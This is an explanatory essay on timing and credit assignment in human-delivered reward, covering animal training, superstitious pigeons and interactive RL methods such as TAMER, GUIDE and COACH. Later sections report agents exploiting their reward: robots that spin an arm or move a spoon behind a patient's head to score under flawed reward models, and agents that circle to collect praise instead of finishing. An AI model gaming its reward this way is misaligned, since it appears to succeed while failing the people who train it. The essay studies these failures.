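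Detection dogs offer a better test, because they often work at a distance from the person with the reward. In *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 28 young Labradors to find a target smell and sit beside it, with a ball as the reward. Half of the dogs also heard a click at the moment they got it right. These dogs needed fewer trials, alerted more accurately and showed the position of the smell more precisely when they searched a new area. They also kept responding for longer when the ball stopped coming, although they still heard the click.

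The trainer had to know which group each dog was in, and could have treated the groups differently without meaning to. Still, the difference from the puppy experiments makes sense, because a marker is most likely to help when the reward cannot arrive in time and adds little when the trainer can give food immediately.

### Spreading a reward over recent actions

A learning agent doesn't need a clicker, because a key press both marks an action and rewards it, and the program receives it almost instantly. The remaining delay is the trainer's, and the harm depends on how much the agent does in the meantime. Knox and Stone judged from experience that a trainer can label single actions when they come several seconds apart, but not when several come each second. Their Tetris agent took less than one action a second, so TAMER could apply each key press to the latest action. The Mountain Car agent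 took a step every 150 milliseconds, so it had taken several more by the time a trainer reacted to one.

Knox and Stone's remedy assumes that each press is about one action and works out how probable it is that the trainer meant each of the recent ones. It needs a probability density, f, which describes how long people take to respond. The credit for an action is the area under f for the period when the action took place, measured backwards from the press:

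credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = seconds since the action ended to x = seconds since it began

The credits add up to one. Knox and Stone set f to zero below 0.2 seconds because they assumed nobody can respond faster. For Mountain Car they used a uniform density from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so they assumed every delay in that range was equally likely and no other delay was possible.

Suppose the trainer presses the reward key just as an action ends. That action began only 0.15 seconds ago, too recently for the trainer to have judged it, so it gets no credit. The action before it took place between 0.15 and 0.30 seconds ago. It overlaps the 0.4-second range from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds ago by 0.1 seconds, so it gets 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, of the credit. The two actions before that lie wholly within the range and get 0.15/0.4, or 0.375, each. Earlier actions get no credit.

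TAMER then multiplies its prediction for each action by that action's credit, adds up the results and compares the total with the press. With the same settings as for the robot at the junction, a press of +1 raises the three predictions by 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.1875, instead of a single one by 0.5. It takes repeated presses to identify the action the trainer meant, because that action gets a share of the credit each time, while the actions around it vary and receive both praise and blame.

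This works only if the density covers the trainer's real delay. If the trainer is responding to an action from 0.9 seconds ago, that action gets no credit, and TAMER strengthens three later ones instead.

Delays of that length are probably common. Knox and Stone supported their 0.2-second minimum with a 1984 study of response times by William Hockley. *A Need for Speed* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016) cites the same study for average response times of 0.54 to 1.09 seconds. Most of that range lies above Knox and Stone's upper limit of 0.6 seconds. Hockley's subjects were doing search tasks, so the figures are only a rough guide to how fast people judge a car.

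Even so, people trained the Mountain Car agents well, probably because a car gathering speed pushes the same way for many steps in a row. Its action 0.9 seconds ago was therefore usually the same as its action 0.5 seconds ago. The same timing mistake would do more harm in a task where each action differs from the last.

### Trainers who wait for the result

Feedback can be late because trainers wait to see the result of an action, as well as because they take time to react. In the Bowling experiment of *Deep TAMER*, by Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), the agent positions the player, releases the ball and can make it spin as it rolls. The trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback usually came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered.

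TAMER relies on trainers to judge an action by its likely outcome. The Bowling trainers apparently preferred to wait for the actual outcome, which is sensible for beginners who can't judge a throw by its first half-second. A dog owner with a clicker can't wait, because the dog will have done something else by then.

Warnell and colleagues allowed for delayed feedback with a wider density, uniform from about 0.2 to 4 seconds. They compared this with the gamma density that Knox and Stone had suggested, which rises quickly and then tails off. Nine people trained agents with the uniform density and eight with the gamma, and the uniform density gave better results. The groups were small, but the shapes of the two densities explain the difference. The gamma density puts only about 1% of its area between two and four seconds, while the uniform density puts more than half there. With the gamma density,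 the agent gave nearly all the credit to frames in which the ball was already rolling or the pins were falling.

A wide density also gives credit to many actions that the trainer did not mean. With steps of 150 milliseconds, a window from 0.2 to 4 seconds would cover about 25 actions and give each about 4% of the credit. Bowling runs at about 20 steps a second, so the window there covers about 76 actions. Deep TAMER partly makes up for this dilution by storing all the feedback and learning from it repeatedly, which is practical because the trainers supplied about a thousand signals in 15 minutes.

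### Delay in newer methods

Designers still use these remedies. The survey *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) lists a fixed delay setting and a probability density as the usual ways to handle late feedback. *CREW* (2024), a platform for research on people working with AI, keeps a credit window in a version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions, such as steering by any angle.

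*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applies Knox and Stone's scheme, with a gamma density, to spoken feedback. Speech may need a different curve from key presses because a speaker has to choose a word and say it. Skinner objected to the whistle for much the same reason.

GUIDE, the method that supplied the ratings for Ji and Chen's work, handles delay more simply. In *GUIDE: Real-Time Human-Shaped Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had trainers give ratings continuously with a mouse pointer, so the software could shift the whole stream back by a fixed amount. The shift was two seconds for Bowling and one second for the maze games Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek.

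Zhang and colleagues chose these figures after trying the games themselves. They did not set a separate delay for each of the 50 people who then trained agents, although they acknowledge that delay varies between people as well as between tasks. With a rating every half-second, every rating from a trainer half a second slower than the setting would arrive one step late. Averaging can remove occasional slips, but not a constant error like this. Ji and Chen's comparisons of nearby ratings can't remove it either, because both ratings in a pair would belong to earlier behaviour.

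One result suggests the trainer's speed matters. People who did better on a reflex test tended to train better agents for Hide-and-Seek, in which the target runs away. Zhang and colleagues think faster responses matched the feedback more closely to the behaviour. But attentive people also do well on reflex tests, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

In the two maze games, the agents that the 50 trainers taught with GUIDE did much better than agents trained with an improved version of Deep TAMER, with success rates up to 40 percentage points higher. In Bowling, the two methods' results were close. The comparison can't show whether a fixed shift is better than a window, because GUIDE also uses finer ratings and adds the task's own reward.

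A regular delay is easier to correct in a program than in a dog, because software can store the agent's last few seconds of behavior and assign a rating to part of it afterwards. But somebody has to know how long the delay is, and a setting based on the designers' reaction times may not suit the people who use the system.

### Reward for actions not yet taken

Q-learning can partly make up for late feedback without a density like TAMER's, because it passes value back to earlier steps. If γ is 0.9 and a reward arrives three steps late, the action that earned it can eventually receive 0.9³, or about 73%, of the reward's value, as long as the same steps follow it each time. The steps in between gain even more. But Q-learning passes value only backwards, so if the reward comes before the action the trainer has in mind, that action gets nothing. The same is true of TAMER, because its density covers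 only past actions.

People do give rewards early. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, the virtual robot in the kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Not all the trainers were lay trainers, since some knew about machine learning (the average knowledge score was 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7).

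The trainer sent a reward between −1 and +1 by dragging the mouse up or down, and could click on an object to show what the message was about. The researchers recorded these clicks but did not pass them to the learning algorithm, which applied every reward to the latest step. The instructions clearly described the messages as feedback.

Many trainers used object rewards as guidance. For eight people, fewer than half of these rewards concerned the last object Sophie had used. The clearest case involved the bowl and the tray, which began empty on the shelf. Trainers had no reason to praise Sophie for an empty bowl, so if they rewarded the bowl while she faced the shelf, they could only have meant "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 trainers gave such a reward. In interviews, many said they had used these rewards to point out the next object.

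The algorithm instead applied the reward to the action Sophie had just taken. Suppose Sophie has just turned to the shelf and the trainer gives the empty bowl a reward of +1, as a hint to pick it up. With Sophie's learning rate of 0.3 and all values at zero, the reward raises the value of turning to the shelf by 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at zero. Sophie may then pick up the spoon, and the trainer will see no sign that the hint worked.

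The trainers noticed this. Many tried object rewards at first but later dropped them, and some told the researchers that they didn't seem to work. Seventeen of the 18 eventually taught the task, so early rewards did not ruin the training, though the study had no comparison group to measure how much they slowed it. The trainers praised more than they criticised, and they gave more rewards per action as the session went on. Thomaz and colleagues point out that Q-learning benefits more from rewards near the beginning.

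The interface probably encouraged guidance, because it let people point at a bowl by clicking on it, which they could not have done with only two keys. The study therefore shows that people want to direct a learner's next action, but not how often ordinary key presses come early. Early presses may also happen in fast tasks. A trainer who sees a car about to reach the top of a hill can press before it arrives, and Knox and Stone's 0.2-second minimum then excludes the steps that the trainer is praising.

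Skinner's rule against drawing a dog's attention to the target would have ruled out praising the bowl. For an agent, a better solution may be to give people a separate way to guide it. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which Suay and Chernova let users guide a real robot. Guidance made more difference when the robot had more states to deal with, presumably because the robot then had more useless actions to avoid.

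### An agent that slows down

All the remedies so far try to interpret whatever feedback arrives, without changing the agent's speed. Peng and colleagues instead gave the trainer more time. Their learner appeared on the screen as a dog and had to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The program kept a probability for each task the trainer might have in mind, updated the probabilities after every reward, punishment or silence, and acted on the most likely task.

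The virtual dog moved slowly when the program was unsure which action was best and quickly when it was confident. The program measured its uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability that a given action is the best one. The entropy is zero when one action is certain and rises as the probabilities become more equal. This formula turned it into a time per step, T, in seconds:

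T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

The dog takes 0.51 seconds per step if one action is certain, and 0.72 seconds if one has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. With two equally likely actions it takes 1.81 seconds, and with four it takes almost exactly 2. Most of the slowdown comes at fairly low uncertainty, as soon as the dog has a real choice to make.

Peng and colleagues chose the limits of 0.5 and 2 seconds partly from Hockley's response times. At the faster speed, an average response could easily come after the dog had begun its next step, while the slower speed would usually leave more than enough time to respond.

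They recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, after excluding those who failed a basic test of the controls. Each person trained two dogs in the same three environments. The dogs moved at a constant fast speed, a constant slow speed, or a speed that varied with the program's uncertainty.

People gave feedback on a larger share of the variable-speed dog's steps when it was moving slowly. It needed significantly fewer steps than the fast dog to find a correct way of carrying out the command, without taking significantly more time, and it took less time than the slow dog. Varying the speed therefore made learning more efficient, but the three dogs did not differ significantly in how often training succeeded.

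A slower dog may get more feedback because people have time to press, or better feedback because they press before the next step begins. The experiment does not separate these two possible causes, because Peng and colleagues counted the presses but did not check which step each trainer had in mind. One participant supported the simplest explanation: "I feel less stressful when the dog slows down".

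According to a Washington State University press release, *Animal training techniques teach robots new tricks* (2016), the slower movements let users know the dog was unsure. In their paper, Peng and colleagues reported no evidence for or against trainers interpreting the speed that way. They explained the change of speed to some participants, who gave more feedback than the others but got similar results in accuracy, time and number of steps. Slowing down seems to help even when the trainer doesn't know the reason for it.

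However, 73% of the people who had a preference chose the dog with the constant speed, because they found it easier to predict or control. Those who liked the variable speed often said it made the dog seem more responsive and more like a real one.

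## Reward that lands on the wrong behaviour

A reward that comes a second late can strengthen whatever the learner did in that second. A reward can also strengthen the wrong behaviour without any mistake in timing. An owner who puts down the dinner bowl at six o'clock doesn't mean to reward anything, but if the dog happens to be barking at the door, the food may teach it to bark there. This accidental reinforcement is probably rarer in animals than its fame suggests, but some learning agents are very susceptible to it.

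### Pigeons on a timer

Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), kept pigeons at three quarters of their normal weight so that they were always hungry, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds, a clock brought a food hopper within reach for five seconds, regardless of what the bird did.

Six of the eight birds nevertheless developed rituals so distinct that two observers' counts of them agreed perfectly. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. The birds had not noticeably done any of this before the feeding started.

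Skinner explained the rituals by chance pairing. A bird becomes more likely to repeat whatever it was doing when the hopper appeared. If the next food comes before that tendency has faded, the bird will probably be doing the same thing when the hopper returns, which strengthens the tendency further. The interval matters because each unrewarded repetition weakens the tendency, and because pigeons behave more uniformly just after eating than later. An interval of fifteen seconds worked very well and one minute much less well, although Skinner lengthened the interval to two minutes for one bird without weakening a ritual it already had.

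One bird that got food only once a minute gradually turned a jerk of the head into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hop came back when he restarted the food. He then stopped the food again until the hop died out. When regular feeding resumed, the bird developed a different habit, walking about the cage, and the hop never returned. The change fits a chance pairing of food and movement, since a new run of coincidences could easily reinforce a new movement.

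But the 10,000 hops come from a single bird. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that Skinner did not report how many sessions he ran, how he identified the responses, or how closely each response preceded the food. Skinner also conceded that feeding by the clock is not quite neutral, because it favours whatever pigeons often do 15 seconds after eating, and this turned out to be the weak point.

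### What hungry pigeons do anyway

In *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971), Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the study with better records. An observer pressed buttons to record sixteen kinds of behaviour, which showed what each of six pigeons was doing in every second between feedings. Four birds got free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds. The other two had to peck a key for their food, and two of the first four later had to as well.

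Every bird settled into a routine. Just after eating, it might turn in circles, flap its wings or move along the wall, and these activities varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval it switched to one activity, almost always pecking at the wall around the feeder, and kept at it until the food came. Birds that had to peck a key for food followed much the same pattern as birds that were fed whatever they did.

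The way this pecking developed is the strongest evidence against chance pairing. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds on free food spent more time with their heads in the feeder opening than on anything else, so food followed that behaviour most often. If chance pairing were the cause, the behaviour should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having pecked in none of the earlier ones. Pigeons peck at food, and Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the approach of feeding time had begun to set off the same response, although they admitted this did not explain every case.

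Timberlake and Lucas ran nine experiments for *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985) and saw little pecking. After eating, their birds often circled away from the feeder, then came back and stepped from side to side along its wall, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. The birds behaved so similarly that coincidence was very unlikely to be the cause.

Timberlake and Lucas then tried to change this behaviour with reward. They trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, so that free food would at first follow those actions most often. Both habits declined rapidly, although the birds trained to turn kept moving about more than the others. In another experiment, they withheld food whenever a bird was near the feeder wall. All four birds still began to step and bob there, and one continued despite the withheld food. When they extinguished the behaviour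 in a further group and then resumed feeding, the same behaviour returned, which had not happened with Skinner's hopping bird.

They concluded that frequent food triggers parts of a pigeon's normal foraging. When they moved the feeder to the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked around it with their heads towards the ground, like pigeons looking for scattered grain. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) describes a comparison of species that supports this view. Ring-necked doves on free food behaved much as pigeons do, while chickens mostly scratched and pecked at the floor, which is how their wild relatives forage.

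### Where chance does leave a mark

Reward still has some effect in these experiments, and Timberlake and Lucas accept that it can alter the final form of the behaviour. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) measured this in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior* by tracking the heads of three pigeons with cameras. When free food came every 15 seconds, the birds moved back and forth along the feeder wall. The researchers then gave food only when a bird raised its head into an invisible sphere, three centimetres across, near the back of the cage. Afterwards, they made the food free again.

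The birds combined the two habits by heading towards the sphere after eating, although it no longer earned them anything, and then returning to the feeder wall before the next food came. Two still did this reliably in their last sessions, one after 20 sessions and the other after 33. The third made shorter and less regular trips. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that the birds had learned a superstitious chain, in which a useless trip led to the behaviour that came before food.

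A careless trainer can produce such a chain without any clock. Cuellar (1972), in *Some Discriminative Functions of an Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement*, recounts what Ferster and Skinner saw when they taught pigeons to peck a key. If the trainer gives food just as the bird's head moves past the key, the bird often learns to swing its head back and forth beside the key. The swinging can last a long time and take up so much time that the bird cannot peck fast. Another bird learned to peck the panel next to the key before it pecked the key itself. Both useless movements persist because food keeps coming soon after them.

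People also repeat useless actions that happen to come before a reward. Ingvarsson and Fernandez review an experiment by Catania and Cutts in which pressing one button earned rewards and pressing another never did. Most participants pressed both, but they stopped pressing the useless button when the experimenters prevented rewards from coming soon after a switch between buttons. Rewards given regardless of behaviour have a weaker effect. When Ono gave 20 students three levers and rewarded them on a timer, only three students developed consistent superstitions. Therapists who give attention or treats on a timer to reduce harmful behaviour rarely report accidentally strengthening it.

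Animal research therefore predicts less superstition than Skinner's paper does. One stray biscuit probably won't give a dog a lasting ritual, but if its owner always rewards it after it spins round and then sits, it may well learn to spin before sitting.

### A light that had nothing to do with the food

A coincidence can also involve the learner's surroundings. In 1957 Morse and Skinner trained a pigeon to peck an orange disc for food, which became available at irregular intervals averaging 30 minutes. Once an hour, a blue light lit the disc for four minutes. As Cuellar explains, the light's timing was unrelated to the food, but the light came to control the pecking. In some cases the pecking sped up whenever the light was on, and in others it fell to a low level. Morse and Skinner wrote that the first effect "might be called a positive sensory superstition" (reproduced in the B. F. Skinner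 Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41*, 2024).

Cuellar tried a similar procedure on two pigeons, with a red light and food about once a minute. Each bird pecked faster under the light at some stages and more slowly at others. The direction of the effect was stable in one bird and kept changing in the other. Cuellar attributed the faster pecking to periods when food had happened to come often while the light was on.

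Ingvarsson and Fernandez offer another explanation for results like these. A key that lights up shortly before food arrives can make a pigeon peck even if pecking earns nothing, so the light may have triggered the pecking directly. This explains faster pecking better than slower pecking. There were too few birds to settle the question, but the possibility is important for machines because an agent could make the same mistake with anything it can detect at the moment of reward.

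### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Pigeons that act as if they had produced food that arrived on its own may be unable to tell the difference. In *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023) tested this on six pigeons, following an experiment that Killeen published in 1978. Each bird pecked at a blue key until it went dark. On half the trials a peck turned the key off, and on the other half it went off by itself. The bird then chose between two side keys, one of which was correct if its peck had turned off the blue key and the other if it had not. In further conditions, a three-second blackout or three seconds of food came before the choice.

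The pigeons judged fairly accurately when the key simply went dark. They did worse after a blackout and were close to chance after food. Extra training did not significantly improve their scores. When an event happened by itself, the birds were more likely to get it wrong if they had just pecked.

The birds did poorly with food, but they did not choose "I did it" too often, as they would have if they habitually took the credit. The result therefore doesn't support Skinner, whose birds were also working with food. Their one consistent bias was towards the right-hand key, which meant "I did it" for three birds and "I didn't" for the other three. The food may also have made them forget, since eating took time and turned them away from the keys. So pigeons can partly tell what they have caused, and they don't assume by default that they caused everything good that happens.

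### A learner without feeding instincts

A learning agent has no foraging behaviour for a reward to trigger, so the accounts that fit pigeons best don't apply to it. Skinner's account fits many agents better than it fitted pigeons, because it describes a simple update rule that strengthens whatever came just before the reward. This is an inference from how the algorithms work. The robot at the junction illustrates the consequence.

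Suppose the robot uses TAMER, which always takes the action with the highest prediction. All its predictions start at zero, and it breaks ties at random. The trainer has stopped watching and presses the reward key every fifteenth run, like Skinner's clock. The robot wanders until the first press. If it happens to turn left on the run that earns the press, its prediction for left rises to 0.5 (the step size is still 0.5), and it turns left on every run after that. Later presses raise the prediction to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on towards 1. The other predictions never change because the robot never tries those actions again. A single accidental pairing is enough to establish this habit, whereas Skinner thought a few were enough to start a superstition.

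The robot keeps the habit even if silence counts as a reward of zero. The predicted reward for left halves after every unrewarded run but stays above zero, so left remains the robot's first choice. Punishment does break the habit. A trainer who pressed the punishment key on every run would create no superstition, because the robot would keep switching to another action.

The designer can also prevent the habit by starting every prediction above the highest possible reward. If all three start at 2, a reward of 1 for turning left lowers the prediction for left to 1.5, and the robot then tries the others. Occasional random choices also help. When Q-learning chooses by the softmax rule and every action earns the same reward, the three actions' values approach the same number, and an early preference for left fades.

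Both remedies make the robot gather the evidence it lacks. Turning left causes a reward only if the reward is more likely after a left turn than after anything else, and a robot that always turns left cannot make that comparison.

### Constant reward and the policy gradient

Many agents use a *policy gradient* method, which changes the probabilities of actions directly instead of predicting rewards. In a simple version, the agent keeps a preference, θ(a), for each action and chooses an action with probability π(a), which it works out from the preferences by the softmax rule. After each reward, r, it updates all its preferences:

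- for the action it took, θ rises by step size × (r − baseline) × (1 − π)
- for every other action, θ falls by step size × (r − baseline) × π

The *baseline* is a reference level for the reward, often the average of recent rewards. For now, let it be zero, and suppose the trainer gives the same positive reward whatever the robot does. The robot turns left with probability π(left), which raises its preference for left, and does something else with probability 1 − π(left), which lowers it. The expected change is

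step size × r × [π(left) × (1 − π(left)) − (1 − π(left)) × π(left)] = 0

On average, then, a reward that doesn't depend on the action teaches the robot nothing. But each update still changes the robot's preferences, so a chance run of left turns makes further left turns more likely. The table shows the probability that the robot turns left again after several left turns in a row, each earning a reward of 1. The step size, or learning rate, is 0.5.

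| Rewarded left turns in a row | TAMER | Q-learning with softmax | Policy gradient | Policy gradient, baseline of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 45% | 45% | 33% |
| 2 | 100% | 51% | 55% | 33% |
| 5 | 100% | 57% | 74% | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 58% | 86% | 33% |

Such streaks are not very rare, because each repetition makes the next more likely. The policy-gradient robot has an 11% chance of repeating its first action on all of the next four runs. If its actions stayed equally likely, the chance would be about 1%.

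The average update is zero because the changes differ in size. When the robot turns left 74% of the time, another left turn raises the preference for left by only 0.13, while any other choice lowers it by 0.37. But as the probability of left approaches 1, the robot hardly ever makes another choice. Unlike the TAMER robot, it will eventually make one, but perhaps not until long after the training session has ended. An arbitrary action can therefore become a habit by luck alone.

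A baseline equal to the reward prevents this, because r − baseline is then zero on every run and no preference changes. In practice the robot has to learn the baseline from experience. If the baseline starts at zero and closes a tenth of its gap to a reward of 1 after each run, the values of r − baseline are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. The robot goes through the equivalent of ten full-strength random updates before the changes die away, and it keeps whatever bias it has picked up by then.

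A baseline also gives little protection if rewards are only occasional, as they were for Skinner's birds. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives on a fraction p of runs, regardless of the robot's actions, and the baseline is the average reward, p. The average squared difference between reward and baseline, which governs how much the preferences wander, is p(1 − p), compared with p if there is no baseline. The baseline therefore removes a fraction p of the wandering, which is all of it if every run is rewarded but only about 7% if one run in fifteen is.

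Human trainers may supply a baseline of their own by judging an agent against its past behaviour. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, the 2017 paper that introduced COACH, describes an experiment with a scripted virtual dog. In the first two episodes the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third it always behaved passably. People tended to reward the third performance if the earlier ones had been bad and to punish it otherwise. Trainers who judge this way will not reward everything equally for long. This should make constant reward less common, though the experiment did not look for superstitions.

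Some designs remove the random choices that the zero average depends on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) presents a version of COACH, built on deep neural networks, that always takes its most probable action. The theory behind its update calls for random choices, but its designers judged that trainers could not follow an agent that kept varying its behaviour. If an agent using the simple rule above also always took its most probable action, constant reward could only strengthen its preference for that action, because it would never make the other choices that should weaken it. Making an agent's behaviour easier for trainers to follow may therefore make the agent more likely to get stuck in an accidental habit.

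### The missing experiment

No study appears to have tested directly whether agents develop superstitions when people train them. In a simple experiment, researchers could record a trainer's key presses while one agent learns, then give several copies of another agent the same rewards at the same moments, whatever they were doing. If the copies settled on different rituals, accidental reinforcement would be the obvious cause.

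The closest evidence comes from simulations. In *Superstition in Artificial Neural Networks*, Burgos rewarded two simulated networks regardless of the behaviour he was measuring, and that behaviour changed lastingly in both. So a machine with no instincts can acquire a superstition, but we can't tell from this how often an ordinary trainer would cause one.

*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) reports other simulations, in which a simulated trainer advised an agent that was also learning from its task. When 95% of the feedback was correct, the agent did about as well as with perfect advice. At 80%, it did about as well as an agent with no trainer. Agents did better with unreliable feedback if they sometimes ignored it. The simulated errors were random, unlike many of a human trainer's misjudgements.

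### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

Reward models, which stand in for the person while the agent trains, provide better evidence for the machine version of the blue light, in which an irrelevant feature gains control because it happened to accompany reward.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied reward models that learn from comparisons. The model gives every moment of behaviour a score and adds up the scores over a whole attempt. If attempts A and B have totals r(A) and r(B), the model's probability that a person prefers B is

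e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match the recorded preferences as closely as possible. The formula does not distinguish a feature that caused a preference from one that merely accompanied it.

Tien and colleagues used three simulated robots. One had to move the tip of its arm to a target, one to feed a patient with a spoon, and one to scratch an itch on a person's arm. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons and checked it on new pairs of attempts. Then they trained a robot on the model's scores and compared it with a robot trained on the true reward.

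| Task | New comparisons the model got right | Success after training on the model | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Fast joint movement had a very weak positive correlation with high reward in the training data, so the reward model gave it a small positive score. The robot spun much faster than any arm in the data, which turned that small score into a large total. On average, the reward model scored this policy at 45 and the policy trained on the true reward at 3.4.

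In the feeding task, the feature was relevant but the model used it wrongly. Nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. A spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth has a position of +10 and a spoon at the mouth has a position of 0, so "a lower position is better" fits the data as well as "a shorter distance is better". The position behind the head is −10, which the model scored above feeding the patient, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

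Morse and Skinner's pigeon could not switch on the blue light, so a false belief about the light could only change how fast the bird pecked. The reaching robot, however, could control how much of the irrelevant feature it produced. When training searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, a very weak coincidence in the feedback can therefore do far more damage to an agent than to an animal.

Mistaken feedback makes the problem worse. Tien and colleagues reversed 10% of the preferences at random in one test. In others they made the simulated person less consistent, gave more weight to the end of each attempt, or left out pairs in which both attempts were poor. The robots did much worse in these tests, but the reward models still predicted new preferences accurately, so a designer who checked only that accuracy would miss the fault. Some models that were 99.5% accurate produced worse behaviour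 than models that were 98.5% accurate and had learned from less data.

Hiding information from the model also hurt performance. When the model could not detect the food on the spoon, the feeding robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't detect the food either. A lay trainer may well base approval on something the software doesn't record, and the model can then link the approval only to what it does detect.

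The main limit of this study is that the preferences came from a formula rather than a person. This allowed Tien and colleagues to measure the damage exactly, but it does not show how often human feedback produces such coincidences. On that question they could cite only anecdotal reports, from tasks including Atari games and simple robot navigation. Their result with clean preferences still applies to people, since even a trainer who never made a mistake could end up with the spinning arm.

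The fault can also occur without a learned reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for mistakes like those of the reaching and feeding robots, and compares them with a known failure in the game CoinRun. The coin in that game was always on the right, and agents learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin, even though the game had rewarded them correctly every time.

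Removing irrelevant features helped the reaching robot a lot, but it did little for the feeding robot, whose trouble came from a feature it needed. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising both robots' policies for straying from the behaviour in the training data, but this made performance worse. They think it more promising to keep asking for preferences as the robot's behaviour changes. Live training already collects feedback this way, so a person who sees the arm start to spin can punish it at once. But if the coin is on the right in every game the trainer sees, running to the right will look like success and earn a reward.

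## Generous praise and agents that circle to collect it

A trainer can reward the right action at the right moment every time and still teach a learner not to finish its task. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues imagine an owner who wants a dog, Fido, to walk up the garden path into the house, and who gives him a biscuit for every step towards the door. If Fido wants as many biscuits as possible, he should never go in, because he can step back without penalty and then step forward again for another biscuit. Nobody seems to have tested whether real dogs do this, but some learning agents do it reliably, because people praise a lot and these agents maximize the total praise they receive.

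### How much people praise

In the kitchen study by Thomaz and colleagues, an average of 69.8% of a trainer's rewards to Sophie were positive. Most trainers were already giving more praise than criticism in the first quarter of the session, well before she was behaving correctly. The researchers had first thought that rewards were mostly positive because she earned more praise as she improved.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found an even more consistent bias in existing records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Trainers gave more praise than punishment even to the eight Tetris agents that could not clear ten lines a game, many of which averaged less than one.

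Thomaz and colleagues suggest two reasons for the generous praise. People may treat the agent as a pupil who needs encouragement, and several of their participants said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may give up on punishment because a Q-learning agent often shows no immediate reaction to it, so it seems to have no effect. The TAMER records make the second reason less likely to be the full explanation. TAMER lowers its prediction for an action as soon as the trainer punishes it, so punishment can change its behaviour quickly, yet its trainers were at least as generous as Sophie's.

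### Why a loop can pay better than the goal

An agent that adds up discounted reward values a loop by what it will collect on every future lap. If the loop pays an average of c per step, its value is about

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

If c is 0.5, the loop is worth 0.5 when γ is 0, 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 1, its value has no limit.

Many of the tasks that people teach are *episodic*: each attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, and the agent ignores rewards from later attempts when it chooses what to do. Reaching the goal therefore ends the rewards it takes into account. Suppose an agent with a γ of 0.99 is one step from the goal and knows a loop worth 50 key presses. The trainer would have to reward the last step with more than 50 presses to get the agent to leave the loop, and if γ is 1, no number of presses would be enough.

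Knox and Stone called this the positive circuits problem when they first described it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Programmers had already run into it with rewards they wrote themselves, and Ho and colleagues call it a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning.

A trainer who praises progress warmly and corrects mistakes gently will create a positive circuit. On a route of 19 steps with a γ of 0.99, if the trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and ignores each step back, walking straight to the goal earns 17.4, while stepping forward and back for ever earns 50.3. If the trainer subtracts half a point for each step back, stepping forward and back still earns 25.4. The agent stops benefiting from this only when the penalty for a step back reaches about 0.97, almost as much as the reward for a step forward.

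A time limit doesn't solve this. If the agent knows when the attempt will end, its best plan is to stay in the loop as long as it can and reach the goal at the last moment.

The problem affects only agents that add up future reward. TAMER predicts more reward for a step forward than for a step back, so it steps forward. Advise treats praise as evidence that stepping forward is right, so repeating the step gives the agent no more reason to circle.

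### Nineteen stored trainers

Knox and Stone began testing this with the recordings of the 19 Mountain Car trainers. They fitted a reward model to each person's key presses, then used it unchanged to reward a new agent. The agent used a form of Sarsa that could look up to three steps ahead. It made 4,000 attempts at the hill, and the researchers stopped any attempt that lasted 400 steps. They repeated this for 15 discount factors from 0 to 1.

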